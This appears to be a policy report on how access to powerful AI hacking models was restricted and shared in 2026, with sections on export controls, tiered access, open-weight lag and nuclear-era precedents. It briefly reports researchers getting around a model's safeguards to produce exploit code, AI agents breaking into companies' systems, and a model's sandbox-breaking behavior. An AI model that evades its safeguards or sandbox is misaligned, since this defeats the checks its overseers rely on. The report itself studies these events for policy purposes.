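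Only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported were patched. The figure is low partly because it was recorded early, as maintainers conventionally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and partly because some patches come out without an announcement. But Anthropic concedes that it was adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked it to slow down. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to patch on average, but if that average covers only flaws already patched, it leaves out the slow ones.

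Companies fixed their own code much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model that Anthropic sold openly. Those flaws may have been easier cases, but the contrast suggests that having staff and authority over the code mattered at least as much as having the best model.

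At the end of the year, a new figure showed that some participants had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). This total is not comparable to May's figure of 10,000, which counted only serious flaws. Anthropic has not published how severe the 129,000 were or how many the participants fixed.

One participant, the consulting firm Booz Allen, said that a single analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Anthropic now advises heads of IT to assign more people to check and repair what the model finds. In August, it launched a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Its donations to open-source groups had totaled $4 million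 in April.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order did not cover.

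The order came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes conflicting accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known.

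Anthropic later tested its claim. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending itself, so its tests deserve some caution. If they are right about Kimi, though, a Chinese company already offered foreigners the capabilities that the order denied them.

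Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear technical standards. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything. That argument is strong against this order, but it would be weaker against one based on a bypass that unlocked everything Mythos can do. Anthropic expects someone to find such a bypass eventually.

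Nobody had agreed how severe a bypass had to be to warrant a response. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work remains to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could learn it. Amazon's bypass method would score very low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same work.

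### Is using a model an export?

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The regulations let the department tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular export. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein calls the June 12 order the first enforcement of export controls on access to an AI model.

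Handing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rule requires a "release" of the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is one, since the user never sees the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The essay also finds it odd that Commerce barred the citizens of every country under a provision about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, such as Russia and China.

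The government's best reply is that access can give away the technology through distillation. The essay counters that an engineer can, with effort, work back from a compiled program to its source code, yet the same rules do not treat handing over a compiled program as this kind of export. Rozenshtein, by contrast, finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled information. Still, he notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

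A legal technology company sued on June 23, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Export law clearly covers the transfer of model weights, but it is less clear whether it covers access to a model when the developer keeps the weights. Developers that want to share a model safely will usually sell access in this way, so a government that wants to decide which countries get it probably needs a new law.

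### How access came back

On June 26, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to the letter quoted in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Under the terms quoted by Tech Policy Press, the listed organizations and their foreign employees no longer needed a license. In two weeks the government had gone from deciding access by nationality to approving a list of organizations, which is how Project Glasswing already worked.

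The remaining controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 was less certain. Anthropic had restored it to a set of American organizations and said it was still coordinating with the government about access for other organizations in the US and abroad.

In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for testing them.

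OpenAI restricted access to its models without being ordered to. On June 26, it announced that, at the administration's request, it would give a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the US government. In the autumn, it reserved the version of GPT-6 Astra with fewer refusals for organizations at the Red level of its Daybreak program.

### The view from abroad

ENISA had access to Mythos by early June but lost it within weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview version, while ENISA did not. The dispute was between Anthropic and the US government, and ENISA was not involved.

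In April, while JPMorganChase was already using Mythos Preview to look for flaws, India's finance minister called a meeting about the danger the model posed to the country's banks. She told the banks to organize a joint response and hire the best security specialists they could find. CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, was still waiting for access to the model in June.

CERT-In has since received access but uses the model sparingly. Officials are reluctant to send sensitive government code to servers they do not control, so the agency runs small experiments on limited data, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*. Their caution is understandable, because CERT-In had recently disclosed that AI agents broke into Indian companies' data, and the newspaper reported that the agents belonged to Anthropic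 and OpenAI. The newspaper also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency (NSA) use Mythos for offensive operations. If that is true, the US government is using the model for attacks while helping decide who can use it for defense. Indian officials can't easily rule out that the NSA can see what India uploads, although its use of Mythos doesn't imply that it can.

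"Digital sovereignty" usually means a state's control over the digital systems it depends on. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) links models such as Mythos to institutional capacity as well as access. CERT-In shows why both matter, because its invitation did not give it a safe place to run the model on sensitive code. A bank with no one to check and fix the flaws the model finds would gain even less.

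### From invitations to applications

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organizations had them. In October, Anthropic replaced the invitation list with a three-tier application process and moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier, Specialized Access.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current conditions for access. The lowest tier is open to individuals and has a two-day target for decisions. Organizations in this tier must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. The middle tier, for teams that carry out authorized break-in tests, also requires background checks and company-controlled devices. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for a year and employs two certified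 testers. The target for decisions on this tier is two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the highest tier, which covers tests of systems such as power grids and the networks that banks use to pay each other. The US government would therefore take part in deciding whether a foreign central bank that wanted to test its own payment network at this level could do so.

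Organizations that can't get into the program have a partial substitute. Since November, any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5.2 scan its code through Claude Security, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). On December 1, Anthropic announced access for approved US public-sector security teams through a government cloud run by Amazon.

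### Who decided

For two months, Anthropic alone decided who could use the model for defense. The Commerce Department then overrode the company within hours, and the two have shared the decision since. Foreign governments had no formal say at any stage, even though their hospitals and banks run the same software.

The arrangement also served two purposes. In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to secure the world's most critical software and that the United States and its allies had to keep a decisive lead in AI. These aims overlap for allies such as Germany or Japan, but they conflict for a non-allied country that wants its power grid protected and has no reason to want that lead preserved. Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually be best placed to carry on the work. Eight months later, Anthropic and the US government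 still decide who gets access to the highest tier.

### Did defenders gain time?

Restricting access gave defenders some time, though it is hard to say how much. Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Project Glasswing and the public release of Fable 5, whose filters still blocked most of its cyber capability. Rivals caught up quickly on some measures. For example, GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's simulated company network. Anthropic may still be ahead at finding new flaws. It says that one in six of the confirmed flaws Mythos found for an unnamed security firm had been missed by every other leading model the firm tried.

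The head start would have ended if a rival had released a comparable model without safeguards, but OpenAI also restricted its strongest models.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview in April. The lack of a catastrophe since then is only weak evidence that the restriction worked, because it would also be expected if the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared. The repairs are stronger evidence of a benefit, since an attacker who gets a similar model next year will not find those flaws on updated machines.

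Firefox is probably the best case, because Mozilla has worked through the code with one Claude model after another. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, says that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs, but also that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, released only two months earlier. Firefox is very likely safer against anyone using last spring's models. But no one knows how many flaws remain for a better model to find, even in a program whose makers had early access, skilled staff and the power to patch their own code.

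## How long can restriction last, and what should the time be used for?

Withholding a model delays the spread of its capabilities only until someone else builds a similar one and releases it. Defenders can prepare during the adaptation window, which is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. For cyber capabilities in 2026, this window was probably four to seven months. That is long enough to fix many flaws in a web browser, but far too short to replace a hospital's old equipment.

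### Why leaders stay ahead as capabilities spread

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown set out a simple model of this process in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Developers spend money on computing power, which training turns into performance. Each dollar buys more performance every year because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer calculations. As a result, a smaller budget becomes enough to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and the developers with the largest budgets can reach higher levels than before (the performance effect).

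In the basic version of the model, everyone's spending stays constant and everyone learns of improvements at the same time. A company that spends a tenth as much as the leader reaches each capability once its cost has fallen tenfold, which takes about 2.1 years if costs fall threefold a year. An individual with a ten-thousandth of the leader's budget gets there after about 8.4 years, by which time the leader has made another 8.4 years of progress. Real leaders also raise their spending and keep some discoveries secret, which widens the gap.

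The largest developers may be able to use their lead to protect everyone else. Suppose today's best model can find every software flaw that next year's cheaper models could find. If software makers use it now and their customers install the patches, attackers using the cheaper models will have little left to exploit. Pilz and colleagues think defense could work this way in cybersecurity if the lead is large enough. The lead is largest over individuals and much smaller over a government or careless company with nearly as much computing power.

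Even a large lead doesn't protect anyone automatically. AI companies may have little commercial reason to defend people who are not their customers, so governments might have to pay the companies to do it. Some defenses also require intrusive permissions. For example, a system that blocks AI-written scams before they reach victims may have to read private messages.

A leader's advantage shrinks when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more now brings almost no improvement, and followers catch up. Near a ceiling, the leader can still run more copies of its model than an attacker can, which helps with work such as monitoring networks. Apart from that, the result depends on whether the capability itself favors attackers. A ceiling helps the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws, but it would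 not help against toxins that each need their own antidote.

A lead also helps much less if the capability strongly favors offense, even without a ceiling. Faster vaccine design, for example, would not remove the months of testing and production, and the developer would still have to know which pathogen to expect.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues give two examples of falling training costs. The cost of training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold a year.

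Anson Ho and other researchers, several of them at Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. If the price of computing also halves every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips, the cost of reaching that level falls about fourfold a year. Across the 95% interval, the yearly fall ranges from about 2.6-fold to 7.5-fold.

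The table shows what rates of 3 and 6 times a year would do to a capability that costs $100 million to train today.

| | Cost falls 3 times a year | Cost falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | $33 million | $17 million |
| After 2 years | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| After 3 years | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| After 4 years | $1.2 million | $77,000 |
| Time until it costs $1 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

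The last row is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate. The difference between the two rates matters greatly to a government that needs three years to harden its power grid. But the calculation covers only computing costs. A group with $1 million would also need data and people who know how to train a model.

Most attackers will never train a model themselves, because they can wait for a company to publish one. The cost of training therefore affects them only by affecting that company.

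### How far open-weight models trail

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. For each day, its analysts took the best open-weight model so far and found the most recent date when the overall leader at the time was not significantly better. This method counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. The lag would be six months if the open-weight model needed a higher estimated score.

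Both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that people testing Chinese models privately may run them through outside providers that degrade their performance, which would make the gap look too large. Epoch AI's method also leaves out unreleased models, which may be the strongest.

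AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as frontier models released four months before it. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

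These figures do not mean that open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview, which was a large jump in capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. A joint test by CAISI and AISI found that the next open-weight leader, Kimi K3, was also far behind at developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Kimi K3 helped with offensive work without refusing, so an attacker would not have to get around any safeguards.

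Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking skill, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. GLM-5.3 outscored both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws. But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* placed it 6 to 7 months behind the frontier on a broader cyber index. That means that at release it roughly matched the frontier of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

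Restriction can last for much less time than falling training costs alone would allow, because well-funded companies keep publishing their models' weights. If the leading open-weight developers stopped, attackers would have to wait longer. Once the weights are public, the computing needed to run a model is a small obstacle. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

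### The case for relying on defenses

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that lasting restriction is the wrong goal. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she distinguishes rules aimed at the most advanced models from those aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Controls on large computing clusters can help with the most advanced models because few organizations can build them. But a fixed capability gets cheaper to develop every year, so a rule against it has to cover more and more people.

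Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She proposes treating the lag between leading and widely available models as an "adaptation buffer" and using it to build defenses. Her examples include helping infrastructure companies rework their security, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a major cyberattack.

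Toner accepts restrictions that lengthen the buffer by months or a few years. Better forecasting also lengthens it, because defenders can start earlier. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to providing meaningful help. The trial by Hong and colleagues later found that models of that period gave novices no clear benefit, so her warning may have been early. An early warning does relatively little harm if governments respond by preparing for pandemics, which they should do anyway, but it does more if they withhold a useful model from biologists.

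In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject nonproliferation as a policy. They favor resilience, which they describe as acting before harm occurs so that it does less damage. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI. They worry that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and deny defenders the tools they need, while determined attackers train their own models.

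Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can calculate whether a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, since expert estimates of catastrophic risk differ by orders of magnitude. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This is a good reason to fund defenses but a weaker reason to oppose restriction, because allowing a release also rests on a guess about risk, and nobody can take the weights back if that guess is wrong.

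Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, offers a precedent from software security. For years, free programs called fuzzers have tested software with large numbers of unusual inputs and found flaws far faster than people could. Governments did not restrict fuzzers, and they became standard tools for defenders. This precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because a fuzzer mostly reports that a program crashed, while the models that took over AISI's Zero Energy network planned and carried out the whole attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that defenders had a very bad period when internet worms first appeared, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

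In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make attacks harder, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software. He prefers technologies that don't require trust in a central authority, because he thinks a world where only one company or government can defend everyone would itself be dangerous. In 2025, he added that he would consider an emergency power to cut the world's available computing by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, though only to gain time.

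*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats adaptation as a complement to restriction. It considers ways to avoid a harmful use, defend against it and remedy the damage. Against ransomware, for example, police can make the crime harder to profit from, a hospital can block the intruder, and tested backups can let the hospital restore its records if the intruder gets in. A hospital that can't patch quickly may still be able to make backups.

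### The case for restricting longer

The opposing argument is that some defenses will not be ready in time. If defenders need five years to protect themselves and the window lasts six months, they will be exposed for four and a half years. Extending the window to 18 months would cut that by a year, even though the defenses would still be far from complete when the restriction ended. Where a single attack could kill millions, one safer year could justify a costly restriction. But finishing the defenses a year sooner would reduce exposure by the same amount, so governments should compare what each would cost.

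The argument for restriction is strongest where no adequate defense is in sight. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments may then have to limit the spread of a capability, and should prepare to do so before they are sure it is necessary. Restricting early is also easier, because only a few large developers have to cooperate. A pause is unlikely to work once dozens of companies can develop the same capability.

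Opponents reply that such a restriction would have to last indefinitely and become more and more intrusive. Suppose a law covers training runs that cost at least $100 million. If costs fall threefold a year, regulators who want to keep controlling the same capability must lower the threshold to $1 million after 4.2 years and to $10,000 after 8.4. If costs fall sixfold a year, the threshold reaches $10,000 in about five years, and regulators would be trying to monitor hobbyists. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments would end up licensing models, controlling what researchers publish and perhaps restricting their movements. They also warn that if society has neglected its defenses, one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo the restriction.

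Better enforcement could slow this process but probably not stop it. The burden of such a regime is a strong reason not to permanently control capabilities whose harm societies can absorb. That reason is weaker for a capability that could kill millions, because leaving it uncontrolled might be worse, and panicked governments could impose much the same surveillance after an attack.

Toner does not claim that adaptation will always work. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking, or several new dangers might arrive at once. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no experience with that problem.

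### A browser and a hospital

Mozilla can repair and update Firefox quickly. After getting early access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the models and Mozilla's improved techniques for directing them and filtering their results. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* predicts that defenders can now win "decisively".

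That prediction may be premature. Firefox's source code is public, so a fix can appear there before users receive it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would need only one click from the victim. Anthropic also warns that AI makes it much easier to turn published patches into exploits. A few months of restricted access helped Mozilla remove old flaws, but further restriction of American models would not prevent these attacks, because GLM-5.3 is already public. To prevent them, Mozilla would have to deliver its updates sooner after publishing the code.

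A hospital is in a worse position because it patches much more slowly. Henry Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, says that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He concludes that companies should not publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

Clem Delangue, who runs the AI hosting site Hugging Face, takes the opposite view. When OpenAI's models broke into the site during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Delangue says the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more, a claim Papadatos considers overstated. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* argues that the people who draw up approved-user lists cannot anticipate who will be attacked next, and that open-weight models may be the only realistic basis for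 cyber defense in most countries. This is a serious objection to tiered access, though it applies less to a hospital with no security staff, which would gain little from downloading a model.

In an extra six months of restriction, the hospital could disconnect its most exposed machines, separate the rest from the office network and check that its backups work. Those measures limit the damage from flaws it can't repair. They don't fully protect the hospital, because neither the extra time nor a general promise of resilience will replace its scanners. They also need money and staff, and the arguments for adaptation are weakest if governments don't provide either.

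Kapoor and Narayanan think American governments have neglected resilience partly because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas the executive branch can act alone to restrict a company. Its letter shut down Fable 5 within hours, but it could not fix every hospital network that way.

By June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were urging organizations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets their warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users. This is probably right for somewhat older capabilities, but it is too broad if it includes the newest closed models, which still outperformed anything public.

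### Developing the defenses first

In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a middle position they call differential technology development. Governments and research funders would try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include safety features for a dangerous technology, defenses against it, and substitutes that provide similar benefits with less danger. For example, governments have subsidized low-emission energy to replace coal without giving up electricity.

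This approach relies on predictions about which technologies will reduce risk, and those predictions can be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that some compromises fail because the same policy reduces one danger and worsens another. Spreading open-weight models, for example, makes society less dependent on a few companies but makes powerful AI harder to contain. Patching, DNA screening and pathogen detection largely avoid this conflict because they are useful whether the main danger comes from AI, ordinary criminals or nature.

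Governments can use the restriction period to speed up the slow parts of patching by paying for extra staff to help maintain free software and for replacements for old equipment. Programmers can also remove whole classes of flaws by using safer programming languages. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, largely because its programmers wrote new code in such languages. The change took five years, so starting it only after a dangerous model appeared would have been too late.

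In biology, screening DNA orders is a relatively quick measure. Companies that make DNA can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check the customer's identity if they find a match. But in 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognize their DNA. In a small example of differential development, the researchers kept the weakness confidential until screening companies had updated their software, which then caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences judged most likely to work.

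Screening DNA orders protects little if customers can buy from a company that doesn't screen. While AI capabilities are restricted, governments could require screening by every seller, and by the manufacturers of machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. This would not stop someone who already has a pathogen, but it would make one step harder for most beginners.

Pathogen detection takes longer to build, and it reduces the harm from an attack but doesn't prevent it. Cities can sequence wastewater, and airports can test samples from arriving travelers. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak 12 days sooner lets officials start responding when there are one-eighth as many cases. This helps only if they have already decided who will confirm the signal and what they will do next. Collecting baseline data takes months, so a city that starts when a dangerous model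 is first withheld may not have a working system until after a similar model is public.

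## What happened when earlier dual-use technologies were controlled and shared?

Since 1946, governments have tried to restrict the dangerous uses of nuclear energy, biology, chemistry and hacking tools while sharing the beneficial ones. They came closest to succeeding with nuclear energy, where every bomb needs a scarce material that inspectors can weigh. They had much more trouble with living organisms and software, which are easy to copy.

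### Safe and dangerous atoms

Five months after Hiroshima, the US secretary of state set up a committee to work out how the world could control atomic energy. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of its plan, now known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department published in March 1946.

The plan sorted atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. An activity counted as dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into something that can explode, and building the weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though a mine alone can't produce a bomb. An international authority would own and run all dangerous activities. Countries and companies could do the rest, including using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and,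 with some supervision, generating electricity.

Oppenheimer's group did not trust inspectors to police dangerous government-run plants, so it proposed an international authority with its own mines, reactors and laboratories (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The authority would have spread these sites across several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the system collapsed and each government kept what was on its soil. The authority would also have had to do research, because inspectors who had fallen behind the science might not recognize misuse.

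All of this depended on the fact that only uranium could start a chain reaction. Rich deposits of it seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, so the authority would have had a limited number of places to watch. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* observes that control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

The plan relied on "denaturing" to let countries run their own power reactors. Manufacturers denature industrial alcohol by adding something that makes it undrinkable. Oppenheimer's group hoped to denature uranium and plutonium by mixing in another isotope, or form, of the same element, so that the material would still work in a reactor but not readily in a bomb. Because isotopes of an element are chemically identical, a country could not separate them with ordinary chemistry.

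Many people took this to mean that scientists could make nuclear material harmless. Twelve days after publishing the plan, the State Department (1946) released a correction by twelve scientists from the bomb project, including Oppenheimer. They wrote that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself. A country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. They warned against counting on even one year if the country might already have a secret plant.

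Denaturing worked much better for uranium than for plutonium. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5% of the explosive isotope, and nobody can make a bomb from that without enriching it further. Plutonium from power reactors also contains unwanted isotopes, but the Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) concludes that virtually any mixture can be used in a weapon, though some are less convenient. The United States tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* reports that the test succeeded, with a yield below 20 kilotons.

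That test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Jones (2013) notes that the government released only a few facts about it and the missing details have caused much of the controversy. In 1962, the term "reactor-grade" also covered some plutonium that was closer to weapons material than what power stations now produce. But the department's general conclusion about plutonium does not depend on this one test.

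Filtering dangerous knowledge out of an AI model's training data is a kind of denaturing, but it is much easier to undo than the nuclear kind because reversing it takes a little further training instead of years of construction. The 1946 plan also warned that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed", and that nobody should trust an agency that cannot keep redrawing it.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

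President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, to present the plan at the United Nations. In June 1946, Baruch told the delegates that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The original plan relied more on transparency and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. But Baruch demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, and he wanted to stop the Soviet Union from using its Security Council veto to block that punishment.

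The order of the steps was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only later. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union would have to give up its only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, before the United States decided whether to continue.

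The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite defect because it would have required the United States, the only country with atomic weapons, to disarm first and trust everyone else. It called for the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months and left each country to punish violations under its own laws. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three years later.

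Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with better diplomacy. Soviet leaders saw a fundamental risk in any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans, and many powerful people on both sides did not want an agreement. By mid-1946, the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch's changes therefore may not have affected the outcome much, but he ran into a general problem, because any leader that keeps its advantage while rivals reveal theirs is asking them to rely on its goodwill.

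### Atoms for Peace

For several years after 1946, the United States mostly kept its nuclear technology secret. The Soviet Union and Britain built nuclear weapons anyway, and in December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology instead. His program, Atoms for Peace, gave countries reactors, fuel and training if they promised to use them peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that countries did not use it for weapons.

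Some of the early sharing was careless. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, in return for little more than a promise of peaceful use. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in a 1974 nuclear explosion, which it called peaceful. The United States also exported research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium, which is close to bomb material. It has since spent decades helping to convert or close more than 100 such facilities.

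Suppliers responded to India's test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to hold back the most sensitive technology, mainly plants that enrich uranium and plants that extract plutonium from used fuel (reprocessing). Both have legitimate civilian uses, but they also produce the material for bombs. In 1977, the IAEA also stopped helping countries with either kind of plant.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchanges

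The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned these separate deals into a general bargain. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV recognizes their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. In Article VI, all members, including the five recognized nuclear powers, promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament.

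Some of these promises are easier to check than others. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, but no inspector checks whether the nuclear powers are negotiating in good faith. Many countries complain that they honored their commitments while the nuclear powers kept their arsenals. Countries would very likely make the same complaint about a treaty in which the United States and China kept the strongest AI models and inspected everyone else.

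Article IV also creates a problem for the suppliers. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, notes that the right to peaceful technology can include enrichment and reprocessing, so a country can use the treaty to justify acquiring the means to make bomb material. Iran defended its enrichment program this way. A member may also leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

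### Counting the material

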